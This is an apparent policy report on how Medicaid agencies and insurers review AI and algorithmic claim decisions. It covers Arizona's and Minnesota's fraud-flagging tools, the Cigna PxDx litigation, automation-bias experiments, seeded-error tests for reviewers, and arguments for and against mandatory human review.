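AHCCCS has described the human role in several ways. In its *External FAQ* (2026), dated 23 June, the agency promised that staff would still review "all claims." In the July slides for its *Enhanced Claim Prepayment Review Process* (2026), it changed this to "most claims." In a newsletter that month, it referred to "human oversight for all review decisions," which could mean anything from reading each claim to monitoring the totals.

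The most useful commitment is AHCCCS's statement in the June document that flagged claims would get a manual review before staff approved or denied payment. If the agency keeps to this, an honest provider who is wrongly flagged should lose time but no money.

A later notice makes that less certain. In the August issue of its provider newsletter, *Claims Clues* (2026), AHCCCS listed 11 billing errors that Alivia would look for from 4 September. Claims containing them "will be denied," and the notice mentions no human step. AHCCCS may regard these checks as ordinary if-then rules, or staff may review the results, but providers can't tell which from the notice.

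Some of the 11 checks could easily deny proper claims. One denies a claim for a CPAP machine, which treats sleep apnea, if there is no record of a sleep study, but the patient may have had the study while another insurer covered her. The heading of the check on braces and similar equipment refers to more than two pieces on the same day, but the text below it denies claims for more than one. The text would deny a claim for a child who needs a brace on each leg, although the heading would allow it.

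As with changes to eligibility software, the agency should test a check like this on old claims before turning it on, because a faulty check can affect many claims. The same newsletter reports that AHCCCS had been wrongly denying nursing facility claims for supposedly missing Medicare information, and promised to reprocess all of them. AHCCCS did not connect the fault to Alivia.

#### Results so far

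AHCCCS does not appear to have published how many claims the tool has flagged, or how many of the flagged claims staff denied. Its *MES Modernization Update* (28 August 2026) confirmed the launch and said the agency was adding new checks every month, but gave no figures.

In October 2025, before the new tool launched, AHCCCS reported a baseline approval rate of 84% for the claims it screened, up from about 60% in January 2024. But it had narrowed what reviewers looked for over the same period, so billing may not have improved by that much. To judge the new tool, legislators would need the number of flags, the share that staff released, the average wait, and how many denials providers overturned through disputes.

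CMS has run a similar pilot in Indiana, and the findings may arrive first. ExecutiveGov's *Brandt* (2026) reported in October that CMS would soon release them and was working with five more states.

### Minnesota's review with Optum

Minnesota's program is older, and the state has explained its steps in more detail. In October 2025 the state hired Optum, a health data company, to analyze fee-for-service claims for 14 services it considered high-risk, including autism therapy, personal care and medical transport. The first round covered more than 80,000 claims, with a similar batch to follow every few weeks, according to *Optum begins Minnesota Medicaid audit* (Becker's Payer Issues).

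Connolly (2026), in *House Human Services Committee Hearing*, set out the process for legislators. John Connolly, then deputy commissioner of the Minnesota Department of Human Services (DHS), described these steps:

1. DHS sends Optum the claims for the 14 services.
2. Optum takes about five days to analyze them and tells DHS which ones it has flagged.
3. DHS staff take about five days to review each flagged claim individually, and release it if they find no problem.
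4. If questions remain, staff may ask for case notes or contact the provider or patient.
5. DHS may refer possible fraud to its inspector general.

This design is better than the one described in Arizona's August notice because an employee looks at each flagged claim before the state denies it. But the five-day figures are typical times, not deadlines, and the slides don't show how long staff spend on each claim.

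#### Delays

DHS warned providers that it could suspend some claims for up to 90 days. Every provider of the 14 services also faced a two-week delay, even if Optum never flagged its claims. DHS used to pay every two weeks for claims from the previous two weeks, but each payment now covers claims from the two weeks before that.

Connolly called this a one-time delay for current providers. They miss only one payment, but every later payment also arrives two weeks later than it otherwise would. The clinic in the example would need another $40,000 in savings or credit to cover the gap. In its notice to providers, the Minnesota Department of Human Services acknowledged that payment delays affect them and asked for their patience.

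#### Findings

Optum said in its January report to the state, *Minnesota Payment Integrity* (2026), that it had run 192 analyses on the 14 services. By 15 January it had reported about $2.9 million in questionable claims that the state had not yet paid.

Optum also analyzed 46 months of claims that Minnesota had already paid. These figures are much larger, and easier to misread:

| Finding | Amount | Share of the $9.4 billion reviewed |
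|---|---|---|
| Clear violations of written policy | $52.3 million | 0.6% |
| Possible savings or recoveries, January report | $1.7 billion | 18% |
| Potentially improper payments, later addendum | $1.0 billion | 11% |

The total comes from KNOX Radio, and the addendum's figure comes from Open Minds' *Minnesota Medicaid Audit Flags $1 Billion In Potentially Improper Payments*. None of these amounts is a finding of fraud, and even a clear policy violation may be an honest mistake.

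The drop from $1.7 billion to $1.0 billion probably reflects changes in Optum's analysis, since both figures cover January 2022 to October 2025. DHS said that many claims Optum first flagged turned out not to be a problem once the company adjusted its analysis to fit program policies, according to CBS News' *Minnesota watchdog urges stronger safeguards against Medicaid fraud*.

The clearest case is autism therapy, where Connolly said more than 90% of claims did not clearly match policies or procedures. A tool that flags nearly every claim for a service barely helps a reviewer find the bad ones, and the policy itself may be unclear. But DHS said that if the system had been running at the time, it would have paused payment on these claims for further review. That could have left most of the state's autism providers short of money at the same time.

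Minnesota's legislative auditor later published a summary of Optum's work but did not verify the findings, so the summary isn't independent evidence that the flags were right.

Optum planned to give DHS "actionable provider suspension recommendations" every two weeks in the next phase. A recommendation to suspend a provider needs much closer review than a flag on one claim.

### When a state must suspend payments

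Under 42 CFR 455.23, a state must suspend all Medicaid payments to a provider once it determines there is a credible allegation of fraud and an investigation is pending. It may do so without warning, but it generally has to notify the provider within five days. Law enforcement can ask for a delay in that notice.

The notice must describe the general allegations and tell the provider that it may submit written evidence. The state must also refer the case by the next business day to its Medicaid fraud unit, or to another law enforcement agency if it has no such unit. The suspension is temporary, but it can last until the investigation and any legal proceedings end, which may take years.

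The state can decide not to suspend, or to suspend only some payments, if it has good cause. The reasons include:

- Patients would lose access to care because, for example, the provider is the only source of a specialized service in the community.
- Another remedy would protect Medicaid's money faster or more effectively.
- The provider's written evidence persuades the state to lift the suspension.
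- The allegation concerns only one type of claim or one part of the business, and a partial suspension would stop the suspect payments.

A reviewer should consider these reasons before the suspension starts, because a clinic may close within weeks. Before withholding payments, Minnesota's DHS contacts county officials so that case managers can prepare to move people to other providers.

#### Whether an AI flag is enough

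The definition in 42 CFR 455.2 gives some support to a state that wants to rely on an AI flag. It allows an allegation to come from any source and lists "claims data mining" as an example. The state needs only an allegation with "indicia of reliability," not proof of fraud.

But the same definition requires the state to verify the allegation, review all allegations, facts and evidence carefully, and act "judiciously on a case-by-case basis." A state that suspended every provider with a score above 90 would be applying a single cutoff without reviewing the facts of any case. The rule does not mention AI or expressly require a human reviewer, but it is hard to see how a score alone could satisfy it.

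The base rate of fraud strengthens the case against relying on flags. In the original example, 160 of the 650 flagged claims were improper. If one in ten of those involved deliberate deception, only 16 of the 650 flagged claims, or about 2.5%, would be fraudulent.

The billing data behind a flag can be much stronger evidence than the flag itself. In September 2026, AHCCCS suspended two linked clinics. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona Medicaid* (2026) reports allegations that the clinics billed for "impossible hours" and for people who were incarcerated, and that they used the name of a licensed professional who said she had stopped working on their cases in 2023. These remain allegations, but an investigator can check each one against time records, jail records or the professional's statement.

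Suppose a tool gives a transport company a score of 94 because it bills for twice as many miles per patient as similar companies. An investigator should first look for innocent explanations. For example, the company may be the only one that serves a remote county, where long trips are normal. If she instead finds, and confirms with hospital records, that the company billed for 60 trips on days when the patients were in the hospital, the state has an allegation it can verify. She should still ask whether the company entered the wrong dates.

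The decision record should state those facts and the explanations the investigator ruled out. A judge would learn very little from a score of 94 alone, and the provider couldn't respond to it with evidence.

The Arizona Auditor General (2025) found that AHCCCS completed preliminary investigations of 980 out of 1,018 low- and medium-priority incidents within 90 days. The other 38 took between 91 and 355 days. During a preliminary investigation, the state can hold only the claims in question and keep paying the rest, so that an honest provider can stay open long enough to be cleared.

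## Testing whether review catches errors

An investigator who checks a provider's records and one who only clicks "approve" can leave the same signature in the file. A manager can use the signature to find out who was responsible, but the agency has to test separately whether that person would have noticed a mistake.

### How review becomes a formality

Reviewers who read the recommendation and skip the case file usually do so because the queue leaves them only a minute per case, not because they decided to stop reviewing. Most recommendations are right, and nobody tells reviewers about the wrong ones, so skipping the file seems to work.

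That experience encourages automation bias. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation even though the file contradicts it (a commission error) or miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it (an omission error). The main risk is commission errors when a tool recommends denials, and omission errors when a fraud tool flags few claims.

The review screen can make errors harder to catch. If it shows only "Deny: criteria not met," the reviewer has nothing to check the recommendation against and is left to decide whether to trust the tool.

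Disagreeing with the tool can also be risky for the reviewer. She can blame the software for a mistake she makes by following it, but a mistake she makes by overriding it is hers alone.

### The Cigna case

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal company documents.

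The claims went through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." Software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who signs the denial.

One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

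One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer found the test justified seven months after the blood draw. The second doctor's letter referred to van Terheyden's records, so the doctor apparently did more than click a button and still reached the wrong answer.

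The medical director who signed his first denial rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to a company scorecard. If she had worked on nothing else for 40 seven-hour days, she would have had about eight seconds for each claim. This estimate doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure, which Cigna disputes, but it assumes the scorecard counted denials, as former Cigna doctors said it did.

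The system also changed which claims were worth denying. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims. When it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, a company presentation estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals would reveal few of its mistakes.

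#### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." In a July statement, Cigna (2023) said that it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after patients had received them, and that the software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. On a separate page about the process, Cigna says that 94% of claims are paid automatically, that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

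Cigna has a fair point about timing. A denial after treatment doesn't stop the treatment, though it can leave a patient with a bill.

The main criticism is about how doctors reviewed the 6% of claims that the 94% figure leaves out. If the 300,000 denials were that 6%, PxDx would have handled about 5 million claims in two months, so both sides' numbers could be right.

Whether PxDx is an algorithm depends on the definition. MACPAC cites a federal definition, written for prior authorization, that describes an algorithm as a series of if-then statements leading to a given output. Matching codes against a list fits that description. The label matters little for testing, because a doctor can approve a wrong result from simple software just as carelessly as one from AI.

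A second insider, former Cigna medical director Debby Day, later said her bosses cared more about being fast than being right, according to Rucker and Armstrong in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*. According to Formulary Watch, she said speed affected raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

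#### The litigation

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They alleged that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors were the ones using the software.

A judge rejected that argument on 31 March 2025. The plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to make the decision while a doctor only "pushes the button," according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge also let the patients pursue a claim under a California law that allows only a licensed, competent professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

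At this stage the judge generally had to treat the patients' allegations as true, so he did not decide whether the reviews took 1.2 seconds. He also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves.

Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer declared that everyone denied through PxDx receives a particular kind of letter, and that no such letters existed for them. The three plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Patients can rarely prove how an insurer reviewed their claims, so an agency has good reason to keep its own records of each review.

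In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial. It did not list the patient's medical record among them.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. On 30 October, the California plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million plan members, Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The court had earlier scheduled a trial for November 2027, so there may not be a finding on how the doctors actually worked for some time.

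The case concerns private health plans and does not bind Medicaid agencies. But the federal rule for Medicaid managed care also requires a qualified individual to make each denial. A Medicaid plan that counted a bulk signature as a decision would now have to explain why the California judge's reasoning didn't apply to it.

### What experiments have found

People can catch a machine's mistakes when they have other evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate, and a tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault had made the tool show some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare how workers treated accurate and inaccurate ones.

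When the tool showed a score that was too low, workers were more likely to send the report for investigation anyway. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher led to services for the family.

The share of investigated reports that led to services or joined an already open case rose from 37% before the county introduced the tool to 44% afterward. This is weaker evidence than the faulty scores, because other things may have changed over the same period. The figures also leave out families whose reports workers decided not to investigate.

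The workers could look up the correct case histories in the county's data systems and were free to act on them, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. By contrast, former employees said Cigna's doctors did not see patient records during PxDx reviews.

Civil servants may also be less deferential to software than critics fear. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a hypothetical decision and advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm's advice more than the expert's.

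That result doesn't show that civil servants catch bad advice, since they could trust both sources too much. Participants may also have been warier than usual, because the experiment took place shortly after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

Clinicians did worse in an experiment that measured accuracy directly. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example toward diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

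| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard model with an explanation | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with an explanation | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of an X-ray the model had relied on. They barely reduced the harm from the biased model, and the small difference could be due to chance. An agency shouldn't assume that reviewers will spot a bad recommendation just because it comes with an explanation.

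Adding a person can make a good tool less accurate. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, presumably because people overrode some correct answers.

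These results are outdated as measurements of AI. The 106 experiments are from 2020 to mid-2023, and Jabbour and colleagues tested models that classified images. Current systems are far more capable and can generate fluent justifications for wrong answers.

Newer work suggests that people still follow wrong advice. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All the physicians had taken 20 hours of AI training. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

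The physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The trial was small, and physicians might do better with real patients. Still, the result suggests that completing a training course does not prove reviewers can resist bad advice.

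More accurate tools may also make review harder, because it is easier to stop looking for errors when they are rare. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each output completes about 70 in a seven-hour day. She will see two or three errors a day if one output in 25 is wrong, but may go more than a week without seeing one if the rate is one in 500.

None of these experiments tested people who review Medicaid decisions or notices for a state, so an agency can't use the results to estimate what share of errors its own reviewers catch. External quality reviews of Medicaid managed care plans won't provide that estimate either, because federal guidance does not require reviewers to assess whether denials were clinically appropriate, as MACPAC notes.

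### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. A low rate could equally mean that the tool is accurate or that nobody is reading the outputs, though a vendor may present it as proof of accuracy.

Suppose three teams each review 1,000 outputs and override 20 of them:

| Team | Wrong outputs from the tool | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Override rate | Errors left |
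|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewers | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| Good tool, confused reviewers | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 40 |

On a dashboard, the three teams look identical. A manager can tell them apart only by finding out which outputs were wrong.

The override rate is still useful for deciding where to look. If one employee overrides 8% of outputs and her colleagues override 1% of similar ones, the manager should have a specialist recheck some of her cases and some of theirs, because she may be the only one reading the files.

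The agency should not set a target for overrides. Reviewers who have to reject at least 3% of outputs will find something to reject, whether or not it is wrong.

### Time, agreement and appeals

Software can record how long each review takes, but an average can hide many very short reviews. If an employee spends 20 seconds on each of 90 cases and 30 minutes on each of another 10, her average is 3.3 minutes. The agency should count the reviews that were too short for anyone to have opened and read the source record.

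A long review time is less informative than a short one, because an employee who opens a case and goes to lunch will appear to have studied it for an hour. Recording which documents she opened helps, although she may open one without reading it.

Managers should use these times to find reviews that were too fast, and they should not reward speed. Rewarding it may create the kind of pressure that Day described at Cigna.

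An agency can also give the same cases to two reviewers, without letting either see the other's decision. Frequent disagreement suggests that the rules are unclear or that someone needs training. Some of the cases should be hard to decide, because almost any two reviewers will agree on the easy ones.

High agreement can be misleading when reviewers approve nearly everything. Two people who each approved 95% of cases at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

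(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agreed on 93% of cases and would agree on 90.5% by chance, kappa would be (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so 93% is much less impressive than it sounds. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because both may have copied the AI's answer. The agency should hide that answer from both reviewers in some cases.

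Appeals provide evidence from outside the review team, but only about the denials that people contest. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 denials, 50 people appeal and 40 win. The agency could report that it reversed 80% of appealed denials or 4% of all denials. Neither figure measures how many of the 950 unappealed denials were wrong.

A specialist who did not take part in the original decisions should recheck a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. The agency should also sort the denials overturned on appeal by cause. If a patient won because her doctor sent a new test result, the first reviewer may have done nothing wrong. If the result was already in the file, the reviewer missed it.

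### Seeded-error tests

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. The agency places known errors among real outputs and counts how many the reviewers find. It needs to take these steps:

1. Choose closed cases whose correct answers a specialist has confirmed.
2. Plant errors of the kinds the tool really makes, such as a missing diagnosis, an outdated rule or another person's wages. A misspelled name is easy to plant but reveals little about whether reviewers would stop a wrongful denial.
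3. Mix the test cases into the ordinary queue. They should look like current work, and reviewers should not know which they are.
4. Block them from taking effect. No seeded denial should ever reach a patient, and no test case should delay a real one.
5. Record whether the reviewer found each error and what she replaced it with. If she noticed a wrong deadline but entered another wrong one, she did not correct the error.

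The agency should tell reviewers that it runs these tests, without saying when. If the tests are secret, reviewers may feel that management is trying to trap them and start rejecting doubtful outputs to protect themselves. This is less likely if the agency first uses the results to fix the screen, the workload or the instructions.

Seeded errors should also be rare. If half the cases in a test are wrong, reviewers will notice and read more closely than usual, so the catch rate will look higher than it is in routine work. Placing 100 seeded errors at a rate of one in 50 takes 5,000 outputs, or about 14 working days for a team that reviews 350 a day.

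Suppose the reviewers catch 62 of the 100 errors. Their true catch rate could easily be higher or lower than 62%, because another set of 100 would give a somewhat different count. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 71%. The method used to calculate this range captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
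| 20 | 12 | 60% | about 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 62 | 62% | about 52% to 71% |
| 400 | 248 | 62% | about 57% to 67% |

A test with 20 errors can show that reviewers are missing most errors, for example if they catch only two, but it is too small to show whether a new screen has raised the catch rate from 60% to 70%.

The agency should also report the catch rate for each kind of error. A team could catch 62 of 100 errors by finding every wrong amount and none of the missing diagnoses. If the most dangerous kind is rare in the tool's real output, the agency should add more examples of it to the test and report those results separately.

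The agency should run this test on a new tool before relying on it. After that, a test every quarter would be reasonable, with an extra one whenever the tool, the rules or the review screen changes.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

A high catch rate isn't enough to show that review helps, because reviewers also change outputs that were right. Three numbers determine the result:

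- *e*, the share of AI outputs that are wrong
- *c*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and correct
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change

After review, the share of outputs that are wrong is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part of the formula covers the AI's errors that reviewers miss, and the second covers the new errors they introduce.

Suppose the AI is wrong 4% of the time, reviewers catch 60% of its errors, and they wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs. The remaining error rate is 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.0352, or about 3.5%. Review cuts the error rate by only about half a percentage point.

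In 10,000 outputs, the AI makes 400 errors. Reviewers correct 240 of them and miss 160. They also introduce errors into 192 of the 9,600 correct outputs, which leaves 352 errors. At six minutes per output, the agency spends 1,000 hours on review to reduce the total by 48, or about 21 hours for each error avoided.

Review reduces the number of errors only if *f* is below *ec* / (1 − *e*). In this example, the limit is 0.024 / 0.96, or 2.5%. If reviewers wrongly change 3% of the correct outputs, the total rises to 448 errors, more than if the agency had used the AI's outputs without review.

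The limit falls as the tool improves:

| AI error rate | Wrongful-change rate above which review adds errors, at a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 4% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.6% |

A team that helped with the agency's first tool could therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if the team works as well as before. The agency needs to measure *e* again after each upgrade by having specialists decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers.

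A test needs many cases to measure *f* precisely. If reviewers wrongly change 10 out of 500 correct test outputs, the estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%, so the agency wouldn't know whether the true rate was above the 2.5% limit.

Rechecking real overrides is more efficient. In the example, the reviewers override 432 of the 10,000 outputs, 240 correctly and 192 wrongly. A specialist who rechecked all 432 would find every wrong override without reading the other 9,568 outputs. The specialist should not know which answer came from the AI and which came from the reviewer.

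The formula counts all errors as equal, which they aren't. Suppose the agency decides that a wrong denial does ten times as much harm as a wrong approval. The same 352 remaining errors can then mean very different things:

| | Errors without review | Errors after review | Harm without review | Harm after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI wrongly denies; reviewers wrongly approve | 400 wrong denials | 160 wrong denials, 192 wrong approvals | 4,000 | 1,792 |
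| The AI wrongly approves; reviewers wrongly deny | 400 wrong approvals | 160 wrong approvals, 192 wrong denials | 400 | 2,080 |

In the first row, review cuts the harm by more than half. It would still be worthwhile at a wrongful-change rate of 3%, although the number of errors would rise. In the second row, review makes the harm about five times as great, even though there are fewer errors.

The factor of ten is a judgment about people's lives and public money, so senior officials should set it before they see the test results. Reviewers can make the calculation possible by recording whether each override changed a denial to an approval or an approval to a denial.

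## Arguments for and against mandatory review

Georgia's Policy 550 requires a person to review every AI output that the Department of Community Health (DCH) acts on, even if tests show that its reviewers add more errors than they remove. Such a result would not settle whether the rule is a good one, because some arguments for and against mandatory review do not depend on how accurate the reviewers are.

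### Reasons to require a reviewer

The most common argument for mandatory review is that reviewers catch errors before anyone gets hurt. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, worries that insurers' tools are increasing denials of necessary care. Its policy, set out in *AMA AI state advocacy and policy priorities* (2024), would require payers to send any recommended denial or limit to a physician in the relevant specialty who is licensed in that state. The federal rule for Medicaid managed care requires only that the reviewer have appropriate expertise. The AMA does not call for similar review of approvals.

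The best reply to the case for mandatory review is that a physician may sign off on an AI output without catching its errors. Call workers in Allegheny County often corrected faulty scores, but clinicians who saw a biased model's predictions became less accurate. The strength of the case therefore depends on an agency's evidence that its own reviewers catch errors.

Reviewers can also consider facts that the software leaves out. The American Medical Association says automation should not replace an individual assessment of a patient's medical and social circumstances. For example, a man recovering from a stroke may meet the criteria for outpatient therapy but live 90 miles from the nearest clinic and have no car.

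But the same freedom allows bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research showing that judges who used risk scores often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score. Individual judgment also adds little when a rule depends only on a fact, such as whether someone earned $580 in a month.

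Review also makes a named employee answerable for the decision. Oregon's test, "If this is wrong, it's on me," relies on that accountability. An employee who may have to explain a denial at a hearing has a reason to read the file and, unlike software, can be disciplined. Whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on how much control she had over the decision.

The person affected may also need someone to talk to. The AMA wants the treating physician to have a chance, before any denial, to discuss the case with the physician who will decide it. A five-minute call could clear up a misunderstanding that would otherwise lead to a long appeal. However, an agency can offer such calls without reviewing every output, as long as the person who answers can open the file and change the result.

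Finally, review can slow the spread of a software fault. The National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group for people with low incomes, argued in 2024 that eligibility systems need better oversight, citing problems that occurred when Medicaid renewals restarted after the pandemic. The group accepts that automation can improve speed but warns against relying on it too heavily.

Suppose a faulty update marks 5,000 people for loss of coverage. Without review, all the notices could go out overnight. Five reviewers who each spend six minutes per case would get through only 350 on the first day, which gives the agency time to notice the fault. If they spend ten seconds per case, they could approve all 5,000 in under three hours. A daily limit on terminations would slow the damage more reliably, although it wouldn't correct any decisions.

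### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policies and related documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches rest on an untested assumption that people can perform this oversight.

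An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign every decision. Human discretion helps only if people know when to disagree with the software, and Green concludes that they usually judge this badly. Policies that require "meaningful" involvement expect reviewers to be able to override the tool, understand it and consider all the evidence. Green finds that overrides often make decisions worse, that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that people still rely too much on automation after training.

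Green's second criticism is that the promise of review makes officials and the public less critical of the tool itself. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing, and so has no use, unless it changes some sentences. He argues that if the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have kept the score from judges until it was more accurate.

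A Medicaid agency could make the same mistake by buying a tool that often misreads medical records and counting on nurses to correct its errors. It would do better to repair the tool or stop using it.

Green's evidence is less useful for predicting how any particular team will perform. Much of it comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, and all of it predates current AI systems. He acknowledges that the Allegheny County study found that staff overrode many errors. A nurse with the full file and half an hour may do much better than his survey suggests, but her agency should have to show that her review catches errors that well.

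#### What he would require instead

For high-stakes uses, Green proposes "institutional oversight," in which an agency must justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before it uses either. He doesn't want algorithms to run without human reviewers.

The agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the tool was. For the others, the answer would depend on how much judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The examples in this table apply his scheme to health agencies:

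| | Decision needs little judgment | Decision needs much judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely the algorithm, such as comparing verified income with a limit | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit, such as setting home care hours |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit, such as matching wage records when names are often confused | People alone, such as judging whether an applicant's explanation is believable |

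If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency would have to test how well they do so. Green suggests starting with experiments on ordinary volunteers, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who will do the work. The agency would also need a plan to monitor the staff and the algorithm together after launch. It would then publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve before the agency could use the tool. State agencies could use a process like the one for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal and respond to comments.

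Requiring experiments and a public comment period before an agency uses a tool would have been useful in Arkansas and Idaho, where the faults became clear only after people lost services and sued. But a small agency can't afford a series of experiments for each tool, and a comment period would delay useful tools along with bad ones. Testing whether reviewers catch errors planted in closed cases would be a cheaper substitute for the experiments.

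DCH already has to approve each AI system before use, so it could make approval conditional on evidence that the proposed reviewers catch the tool's most harmful errors.

### Who takes the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a human operator who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

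Green, citing Elish, describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The system's vendors blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for putting such a system into use.

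A nurse with 63 seconds per case could end up in the same position, with her name on a wrongful denial and no mention in the file of the manager who hired five reviewers instead of 29.

Despite this objection, a reviewer who had the evidence, time and authority to reject an output but approved it unread deserves some of the blame. The agency can assign responsibility more fairly by also recording who approved the tool and who set the caseload. Reviewers should be able to report in writing that they don't have enough time, so that a manager who ignores the warning is held responsible.

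### Delay and staff time

Reviewing every AI output makes people wait for decisions that were already right. MACPAC counts quicker approvals as a benefit to patients as well as payers. Doctronic, a company whose AI system handles prescription renewals in Utah, says delays can be deadly. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, its co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US to people not taking their medication as prescribed. But people also skip medication because they forget or can't afford it, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

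Mandatory review also takes time that clinicians could spend on other work. If software could approve 60,000 requests a year, having clinicians spend six minutes on each would take 6,000 hours. In the same time, they could spend half an hour on each of 12,000 proposed denials.

Delay is a much weaker argument against mandatory review when the decision is to terminate coverage. People whose Medicaid is about to end usually stay covered while an employee checks their case, so a slower decision helps them. A slow denial is less clearly a benefit to new applicants, who have no coverage while they wait and can't appeal until the decision arrives.

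### If AI decides more accurately than reviewers

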